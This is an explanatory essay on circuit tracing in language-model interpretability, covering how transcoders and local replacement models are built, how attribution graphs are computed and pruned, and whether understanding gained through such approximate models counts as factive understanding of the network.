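# Factive Understanding and Approximate Replacement Models in Circuit Tracing

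## What is circuit tracing, and what does it mean for understanding to be factive?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. A researcher picks one prompt and draws a graph of the intermediate steps that lead from the words of the prompt to the word the model outputs. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in a pair of papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by the computations inside them.

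The graph describes the network only indirectly. Researchers train a more readable substitute, called the replacement model, to imitate parts of the network, and they trace the steps in the substitute. The imitation is imperfect, so the old philosophical question of whether understanding is factive matters in practice. Some philosophers hold that it is, meaning roughly that nobody understands a thing through a false account of it, while others disagree.

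### How a transformer produces a word

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every token position then carries its vector through the layers of the network, and each layer changes the vector by adding something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

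$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the equations omit normalization, which rescales the vectors between steps. The final vector equals the initial one plus everything the layers added. This is a large part of why tracing is feasible, since one can separate a sum into its terms and examine what each one contributed.

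The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. Each position produces a "query" vector and a "key" vector. The better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the greater the weight given to information moving from the earlier position to the later one. The table of these weights is the attention pattern. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the layer's neurons. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information, while the MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

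Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The network computes this next token at the position of "is", and only attention can bring it information computed at the position of "Dallas". The network then multiplies the final vector at the last position by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

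### Why researchers look for features

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to read the network's steps off its neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

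This is geometrically possible because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts are active at once, directions that overlap slightly will rarely interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

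Whatever the cause, researchers have responded by looking for better units than neurons. Circuit tracing uses features, which are learned units that are each active on few inputs and that a researcher can often give a readable label. To label a feature, the researcher reads the passages of text on which it is active. If they all concern Texas, for example, the researcher calls it the "Texas" feature.

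The word "feature" can cause confusion because it has two senses, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains. It can mean a component inside the network, which philosophers call a vehicle, or the thing in the world that the component represents, which is its content. For example, the "Texas" feature is a vehicle whose content is the state of Texas.

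Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts. Life scientists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". There may be no single correct list of parts to check a feature-based explanation against, which affects what it could mean for the explanation to be true. But its claims about what influences what inside the network can still be right or wrong.

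### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The network could get from the Dallas prompt to "Austin" in at least two ways. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorized the ending of a very similar sentence during training. Both processes give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the network used.

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph, whose nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the candidate outputs, and whose arrows represent the direct effects of one node on another. They labelled the features and grouped those with related labels. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which in turn activate a "say Austin" group that promotes the output "Austin". A second route begins at the word "capital" and activates features that favour naming a capital, which also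 feed the "say Austin" group. The answer depends on both routes, because the first supplies the state and the second supplies the kind of answer wanted. They also report a shortcut by which "Dallas" promotes "Austin" without going through "Texas", so even on their own account, working out the state first is only part of how the network reaches its answer. They then tested this account by intervening on the network itself, for example by swapping "Texas" for "California".

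The diagram is much simpler than the graph behind it. Ameisen and colleagues discard the nodes and edges that matter least to the output, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The diagram's few labelled boxes summarise it further, and Lindsey and colleagues call such summaries "highly distilled and subjectively determined". They also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of these successes, so it is a favourable case for asking what someone who has grasped such a graph understands.

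### Factivity, for knowledge and for understanding

Knowledge is the standard example of a factive state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the usual formula: S knows that p only if p is true. A traveller with a misprinted atlas may believe, with good reason, that Houston is the capital of Texas, but she doesn't know it, because it is false. Most philosophers treat apparent exceptions, such as someone rescued from a forest saying "I knew I was going to die", as loose ways of reporting a conviction.

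Understanding requires more than knowledge in one respect. A person can know an isolated fact, but understanding involves grasping how facts are connected. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a man who has heard many times that greenhouse gases warm the planet but has never thought about the mechanism. The man knows why the earth is warming, but Páez denies that he understands why, because he can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or if a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. Likewise, a person who has merely heard that Claude 3.5 Haiku "went through Texas" would need some idea of what the network would have answered if the intermediate step had been different in order to understand why it gave its answer.

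Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened also requires truth, and they cite a case from Duncan Pritchard. A man believes that an arsonist burned down his house, when the cause was actually faulty wiring. His story may be detailed and coherent, but he still doesn't understand why his house burned down. For him to understand, the house must have burned down and the cause he cites must be the real one. With a language model, the first condition is easy to meet because anyone can see that the output was "Austin", so the difficulty is in identifying the real cause of that output.

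The requirement also guards against mistaking the feeling of understanding for understanding itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes the two and reports the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. Some philosophers use "intelligibility" or "subjective understanding" for a grasp of how ideas fit together, whether or not the ideas are true. The man with the arson story has this kind of grasp, and a graph with readable English labels on its nodes is very likely to produce it too.

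Few philosophers think that understanding a subject requires all of a person's beliefs about it to be true, because an expert with one mistaken belief about a minor detail would then not understand it. They disagree about whether falsehoods can be central to understanding and what they can contribute to it. Strict factivists hold that understanding consists only in grasping what is true, so any falsehoods a person also accepts are not part of their understanding. Quasi-factivists allow falsehoods that are peripheral, or that a person rightly judges to be true enough. Jonathan Kvanvig, for example, allows false beliefs at the edges of a subject but not at its centre, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to say what makes a belief central. Non-factivists, the best known of whom is Catherine Elgin, hold that falsehoods can be central to genuine understanding,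 and they appeal mainly to the idealized models used in science.

### Understanding why, and understanding what

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of understanding that bear on circuit tracing. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, describes explanatory understanding as something like grasping a correct explanation, and objectual understanding as something like grasping enough of the relations that unify a domain. Understanding why the network answered "Austin" is explanatory, while understanding Claude 3.5 Haiku as a whole is objectual. The first definition requires truth more plainly than the second, because it specifies a correct explanation. Páez reports that nearly all epistemologists treat understanding-why as factive but allow that objectual understanding might not be entirely factive.

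Defenders of the replacement model might therefore say that it offers objectual understanding and should face the looser standard. But an attribution graph has features of both kinds. It covers one prompt and one output, which suggests explanatory understanding, yet it describes a system of interdependent parts, which is how philosophers usually describe the object of objectual understanding. Páez, following Stephen Grimm, argues that the two are one kind at different scales, because to understand why something happened is to understand a small region of a larger system. If so, calling the understanding objectual doesn't by itself justify a looser standard. Páez concludes that factivity is doubtful for both once the explanation relies on models and idealizations.

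Much of the philosophical literature on neural networks is about whether scientists can use them to understand the world, whereas circuit tracing aims to understand the network itself. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, for instance, examines the conditions under which deep networks give people explanatory understanding of real phenomena. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe an explanation of a trained network as a model of a model, because it approximates a network that itself approximates some phenomenon. They argue that a circuit is more informative than a list of influential inputs, but that the information is about the network rather than the phenomenon.

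Factive understanding of a network's answer requires truths about the network, whether or not the answer is correct. The Dallas prompt makes it easy to confuse understanding the network with understanding geography, because the network's answer happens to be correct. Suppose it had answered "Houston". A true explanation of that answer might include a step at which the network treats Houston as the capital of Texas. The step would misrepresent geography, but a person who grasped it would still understand, even on the strictest factive standard, why the network gave that answer.

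It is disputed whether understanding a model requires a stricter standard of factivity than using a model to understand the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) suggests that interpretability aims at factual explanations of how a model behaves, while using a model to understand the world scientifically may not require the same degree of factivity. Páez defends using approximate models to understand the AI system as well, even where they are not entirely faithful to it.

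The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following John Greco, distinguishes the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, from its vehicle, which is whatever represents that thing to us. When a driver uses a gauge to judge how much fuel she has, the fuel is the object and the gauge is the vehicle. If the needle is stuck at half full, she can read the gauge correctly and still be wrong about how much fuel is left.

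Suppose someone studies the Dallas graph until she can follow every arrow and predict what would change if Oakland replaced Dallas. The graph describes the replacement model, which its developers say "incompletely and imperfectly captures the original" and may use different mechanisms. If the network reaches "Austin" by some other route, she seems no better placed than the man who blames the arsonist. If it does pass through Texas, much of the graph around that step may still be false of the network. She understands the replacement model, but in what sense, if any, does she thereby understand the network?

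## How is a replacement model built, and where does it depart from the network?

A replacement model keeps the original network's attention layers, as well as the steps that turn tokens into vectors and the final vector into logits. Researchers replace only the MLPs, which are hard to trace through because their nonlinear step makes the effect of any one component of the residual stream depend on all the others.

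### Transcoders

The substitute for an MLP is a transcoder, a layer that has many more units than the MLP has neurons but uses only a few of them on any one input. Other researchers had already suggested the idea, and Dunefsky and Chlenski (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to trace circuits with it. The standard tool at the time was the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations at one place in a network from a small number of features. Suppose a researcher uses autoencoders to find a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. She can switch off the surname feature on one input and see whether the later feature's activation falls. But this won't tell her whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. The autoencoders describe the MLP's input and output,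 but not how the MLP turns one into the other.

A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. The vector $z$ contains one number per feature, called the feature's activation. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines how active the feature is for a given input. The feature adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, to the output, scaled by the activation. Researchers say that a feature "reads" through its encoder and "writes" through its decoder.

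Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the imitation. The second is the sum of the activations, which is large when many features are active. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity, so she deliberately accepts some of the inaccuracy to get readable features. Dunefsky and Chlenski checked readability by inspecting 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder in shuffled order, without knowing which was which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

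### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues train one large transcoder for the whole network. Its features still read from the residual stream at a single layer, but each can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For layer $\ell$, let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream and $y^\ell$ the output of the original MLP. The activations $a^\ell$ of that layer's features, and the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output, are

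$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The transcoder learns a threshold for each feature. The sum means that features from layers 1, 2 and 3 all help to rebuild the output of the third MLP. Each layer needs a separate decoder matrix for its own MLP and for each later one, so a network with $L$ MLP layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. The small research model on which Ameisen and colleagues tested the method has 18 layers, 17 of them with MLPs, so it needs 153.

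The training loss again has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $c$ is a constant, and $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. A penalty on the plain sum of activations pushes them below their proper size even when the feature is clearly present, a drawback Barez and colleagues describe for sparse autoencoders. Multiplying by the size of the decoder vectors prevents the transcoder from lowering its penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

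The largest such transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues let features write across layers because networks tend to amplify the same information repeatedly from layer to layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification adds another feature to the graph, while a single cross-layer feature can cover them all.

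The two terms of the loss depend only on the MLPs' inputs and outputs and on how many features are active. Training therefore rewards a transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs, whether or not it computes them the way the MLPs' neurons do.

### The full replacement model

Researchers turn the transcoder into a replacement model by running the original network with every MLP output $y^\ell$ replaced by its reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$. The attention layers are unchanged and compute their patterns from the resulting residual stream.

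This model diverges from the network as it runs. A small error at layer 1 changes the residual stream that layer 2 reads, and because the transcoder was trained only on the original network's residual streams, its inputs are now unlike those it was trained on. The errors compound from layer to layer, and even for the 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matches the original's only about half the time on the test prompts.

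### The local replacement model

Attribution graphs describe the local replacement model, a corrected version of the replacement model that researchers build anew for each prompt. They first run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the output of every MLP, and its normalization denominators, which are the numbers that normalization computes from each vector and divides it by. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at the recorded values. Attention still carries information between positions, but how much it carries from one position to another is now constant.

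Finally they add an error term at every layer and token position:

$$\tilde y^\ell = \hat y^\ell + e^\ell, \qquad e^\ell = y^\ell_p - \hat y^\ell_p$$

The subscript $p$ marks values from the run on prompt $p$, and $\tilde y^\ell$ is what the local model uses in place of the MLP's output. The error term is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output on this prompt. It is a recorded constant that the local model cannot compute from anything else.

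With these corrections, the local model reproduces every activation and every logit of the original on that prompt. Both models start from the same token vectors and use the same attention patterns and denominators, so the first MLP receives the same residual stream in each. There the features supply $\hat y^1$ and the error term supplies the rest, so the total is exactly $y^1$. The second layer then also receives the same residual stream, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

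### A small example

Suppose an MLP takes in one number $x$ and computes $x^2$, and a transcoder with a single feature imitates it. The feature's activation is $x - 1$ when $x$ is above 1 and zero otherwise. Its decoder multiplies the activation by 3, so the transcoder outputs $3x - 3$ while the feature is active.

Suppose $x = 2$ on the prompt under study. The MLP outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error term is 1, and the local model gives $3 + 1 = 4$, which matches the MLP. Now suppose an upstream change raises $x$ to 3. The MLP would output 9, but the local model gives 7, because the transcoder outputs 6 and the error term stays at 1. If $x$ had been 3 on the original prompt, the researchers would have recorded an error of 3, and the local model would have matched the MLP there too.

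The agreement at $x = 2$ is not evidence that the transcoder works like the MLP, because any transcoder would agree once its error term is added. One that always outputs zero gets an error term of 4, and one that outputs $100x$ gets an error term of $-196$, so both totals are 4. The same is true of the full-sized model on the Dallas prompt, where the local replacement model would have output "Austin" no matter how badly its features captured the network's computation.

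The size of the error term is more informative, since it measures how much of the output the features didn't supply. But a small error on one prompt doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. A transcoder that outputs $2x$ has no error at $x = 2$, but at $x = 3$ it outputs 6. The transcoder that needed correcting outputs 7 there, which is closer to the correct output, 9.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which approximates a complicated function near a chosen point and becomes less accurate farther away. Both are built around a single point, but the comparison is a little generous because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope at that point as well as its value. For $x^2$ at $x = 2$, the Taylor approximation is $4x - 4$. At $x = 2.1$ it gives 4.4, where the true value is 4.41, while the local model gives 4.3.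 The local model is guaranteed to have the right value at the chosen point but not the right slope, which determines how the output responds to a small change. To find out whether the local model and the network share a mechanism, researchers have to change something in both and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how well the responses match.

### Edge weights

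Holding so much fixed makes direct effects easy to calculate. The remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so that input is a sum of contributions, one from each earlier node. The contributions start at tokens, features and error nodes (which hold the error terms) and end at features and logits.

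The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that would reach the target if that activation were 1. In the simplest case, with per-layer transcoders and both features at the same token position, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, up to the scaling by normalization. It is large when the source writes in the direction that the target reads. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so the full formula adds them up:

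$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ maps anything written at layer $\ell$, at the source's token position, to what arrives at the target's layer and position. It sums every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, but leaves out routes through other features, which the graph shows as chains of separate edges.

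To see the sum at work, put the $x^2$ example back into a residual stream. A token contributes 2 to the stream and the MLP adds 4, so the stream holds 6. A later feature reads it with a weight of 0.5 and therefore receives an input of 3. The graph divides this into three edges:

| Source | Calculation | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token, directly | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Transcoder feature (activation 1, decoder 3) | 1 × (3 × 0.5) | 1.5 |
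| Error node | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

The token also has an edge to the transcoder feature, so the 1.5 can be traced further back. The 0.5 from the error node can't be traced back, because an error node has no incoming edges. In the MLP itself, the missing part depends on the token as much as the rest does. It equals $x^2 - 3x + 3$, which is 1 when $x$ is 2.

These weights are exact for the local replacement model, but the interactions are linear only while the same features stay active. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the construction to diffusion models that generate images, states this condition explicitly. In the example, lowering $x$ to 0.5 switches the feature off. The local model then outputs 1, all of it from the error term, while extending the straight line would give $-0.5$. The MLP would output 0.25.

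### Pruning, grouping and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers cut it down by estimating how much each node influences the output, including its influence through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the small example, the edges from the token, the feature and the error node become a third, a half and a sixth. If $A$ is now the matrix of all the rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

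$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

since $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, $A^3$ paths of three, and so on. Taking absolute values means that an edge that suppresses its target counts for as much as one that excites it.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary and chosen by hand. For a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of an invented security group, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increases the number of nodes kept from 55 to 236. The default has nevertheless become a convention. Hanna and Ameisen use the same two numbers for Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, and the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library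 that implements the method, lists them as the standard settings.

Researchers do the last steps, labeling and grouping features, by hand. To label a feature, they read the texts that activate it and look at the output tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They then group features into supernodes, which are the boxes in the published diagrams. In a prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one because the acronym depends only on the word's initial D and all three feed the same later nodes. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

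Some groups fit their labels less well. When the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues keep such features when they share some aspect that matters for the prompt. That may be reasonable for explaining one answer, but readers can't tell from the label that the group includes such a feature.

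### An inventory of the departures

Some of these steps leave out truths about the network, while others put something untrue in their place. A strict factivist can accept a map with missing footpaths as true as far as it goes, but not one that shows a bridge where there is none. Suppose that someone takes every node and edge of the finished diagram as a claim about the network, and doesn't take a missing edge as a denial that there is any effect. Suppose also that she uses the local model to work out what would have happened if some intermediate step had been different, as a person who understands the answer should be able to do. What she learns departs from the truth about the network in these ways:

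1. The unreconstructed remainder is an omission on the prompt itself. An error node shows how large the missing part is and what it affects, but not what it represents or what caused it. The local model also treats this part as a constant, and that is false as soon as she asks about a change. In the example the remainder stays at 1 when it ought to rise to 3.

2. Frozen attention and normalization are likewise omissions on the prompt and falsehoods about changes to it. The patterns and denominators are the network's own, so the graph has them right, but it can't explain them. It may show that information from "Dallas" reached the position of "is" without showing why attention fetched it from there. If a change upstream would have redirected attention or altered the denominators, the local model gives the wrong consequences. Later work has reduced the omission. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues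 (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add the result to the graphs. The OpenMOSS team replaces the attention layers with more readable units as well as the MLPs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, offers this for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

3. Features that write across layers assert something false about how the network is organized. A feature that reads at layer 5 may directly supply part of the MLP output at layer 9. In the network, the neurons of layer 9 compute that output from whatever reaches layer 9. The graph can thus show one step where the network takes several. Per-layer transcoders, which Hanna and Ameisen use, avoid this falsehood, usually at the cost of longer chains of features.

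4. Leaving out inactive features is an omission. It doesn't disturb the sums, because a feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing. But a feature may be inactive because others suppressed it, and the suppression may be part of why the network gave its answer. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, though with millions of candidates they need some idea of where to look.

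5. Pruning is an omission too, and its extent is partly under the researcher's control. The edges that survive keep their weights, but those into a feature no longer add up to its full input. A reader who did take a missing edge to mean "no effect" would come away with many false beliefs.

6. Grouping omits the differences between the members of a supernode and asserts that they act as a unit. The assertion can be true for one prompt and false for another. The three "digital" features play the same role in an acronym, but they could come apart in a task where capital letters or context matter.

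7. Labels always omit detail, and some of them are false. Ameisen and colleagues report that in their study of addition they took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be one for "a sum ending in 5", because of the text that tended to follow it. They discovered the mistake because they could check the feature against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which is impossible for a feature labelled "Texas". The graph has error nodes for what the transcoder missed, but nothing in it marks a label that is wrong.

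## How much of the network's computation does a replacement model capture?

Of these departures, researchers have mostly measured the unreconstructed remainder, the part of the MLPs' outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Its apparent size depends on the measure. The largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer research model has an error of about 11.5% in the MLP outputs, but the replacement model built from it predicts the same next token as the network only half the time.

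### Agreement and reconstruction error

The 50% figure comes from a test of the full replacement model, which has no error terms and computes its own attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues ran both models on short passages from a public text collection and counted how often the two gave the highest probability to the same token. They kept only tokens that the original network predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. The replacement would presumably get more of the boring ones right, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%. The test also checks only whether the top tokens match, so a bad error at one layer can cause a mismatch, and a near-tie that goes the other way counts the same as a large error.

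Reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's output is from each MLP's output when both receive the original network's activations. The 11.5% figure is a normalized average across layers for a transcoder with 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the network behind the Dallas graph, the error is 21.7%, even with 30 million features. Errors in earlier layers don't affect later ones in this test, which helps explain how the error can be fairly low even when agreement is poor.

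Squared error also weights each part of an output by its size, which is a poor guide to importance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gurnee and others on the vectors that a language model uses for concepts. The experimenters isolated a component that typically held 6 to 7% of a vector's variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of a second concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else instead. An unexplained 11.5% might therefore be harmless or contain the step that decides the answer.

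### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two further scores, which measure how much of an attribution graph runs through error nodes. Both start from the rescaled edge weights that they use for pruning, where the edges into each node add up to 1. Imagine walking backwards from the output, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its weight. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every walk ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token:

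$$R = \frac{\sum_{e} B_{o,e}}{\sum_{e} B_{o,e} + \sum_{r} B_{o,r}}$$

Here $B_{o,s}$ is the influence of node $s$ on the output $o$ along all paths, $e$ runs over the tokens and $r$ over the error nodes. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

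$$C = \frac{\sum_{t} I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_{t} I_t}$$

In this formula, $t$ runs over the nodes that have inputs, $I_t$ is the influence of $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself), and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from error nodes.

In the earlier $x^2$ example, a later feature received a third of its input directly from the token, half from the transcoder feature and a sixth from the error node. If we treat that later feature as the output, then $R = 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6$, or about 0.83, because the transcoder feature gets all its input from the token. The later feature has weight 1 and a clean share of 5/6, and the transcoder feature has weight 1/2 and a clean share of 1, so the completeness score is $C = (5/6 + 1/2)/(3/2) = 8/9$, or about 0.89.

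The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows as chains get longer. If every node in a chain gets a fifth of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.8 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 18-layer model. Completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. They list these numbers beside the graphs for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", so it is safer to read them as an example than as averages. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Shi and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that shorter paths have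 fewer steps where an error node can contribute.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths partly by showing one step where the network takes several, and this raises the replacement score. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence that the replacement model accurately describes the network's computation.

Improving one measure can make another worse. In a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained a set of transcoders for the small model GPT-2 to bring the whole replacement model's outputs closer to the network's. This cut the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities (zero when they are identical) from 0.33 to 0.20 and left the reconstruction error almost unchanged, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They also gave per-layer transcoders an extra linear path from input to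 output. On GPT-2 this lowered the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score, perhaps because the extra path passes on errors from earlier layers.

### Figures from other networks

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. It reports higher graph scores than those for the 18-layer model, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. But its transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so they seem to reconstruct less than the 18-layer model's transcoder does. The prompts may account for some of this mismatch. The example printed in *CLT-Forge*, which has a replacement score of 0.77, is a prompt for the opposite of "large", whereas Ameisen and colleagues chose test tokens that the network was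 uncertain about. The networks also differ in depth and training, so we can't tell from these scores which transcoders are better.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies how language models store facts from a conversation and use them later, reports the highest agreement. On four Qwen-3 models, replacements built with per-layer transcoders had the same top token as the original on 97.3 to 98.7% of prompts. These prompts are much narrower than general text. Each ends partway through a structured record, and in one of the three tasks the next word should be one of only four commands. Each task has 50 prompts, so the best and worst figures differ by two prompts out of 150.

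Mao and colleagues also do not specify whether they kept the error terms when they measured agreement. If they did, the match would be nearly perfect by construction, and rounding could account for the few misses. Their average KL divergence is at most 0.0026, while the GPT-2 replacement, which ran without error terms, was still at 0.20 after the extra training. Easier prompts seem unlikely to explain a more than 75-fold difference. This matters because they found no circuits for storing or retrieving facts in the smallest model, and they cite its 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If that agreement depends on error terms, poor transcoders could still be the reason.

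Work on image models uses different measures again. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measure how often an image classifier still gives the correct label after they replace its MLPs. The two models could be equally accurate and still disagree, since they could be right about different images. Choosing among 100 labels is also easier than choosing among all the tokens in a vocabulary. *DifFRACT* covers even less of its network. Its case studies use transcoders in 16 of the 57 blocks of an image generator, and each graph explains the activation of one feature at one stage of generation. These transcoders match or slightly beat sparse autoencoders, an older tool, but that comparison doesn't measure how much of the computation that produces an image they capture.

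### What is in the remainder

Researchers sometimes call what a dictionary of features leaves out "dark matter". Shi and colleagues point out that the term covers at least three quantities: unexplained variance, graph paths that run through error nodes, and prompts for which the researchers found no satisfying explanation. The published values are 21.7% for variance on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 39% for paths on the 18-layer model, and about three quarters for prompts tried on Haiku. These values cannot be converted into one another.

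Most of what researchers know about the content of the remainder comes from sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and others tried to predict an autoencoder's error from its input activation, using a linear rule. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. $R^2$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 for the squared length of the error and, depending on the autoencoder, from 0.15 to 0.72 for the error vector itself. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

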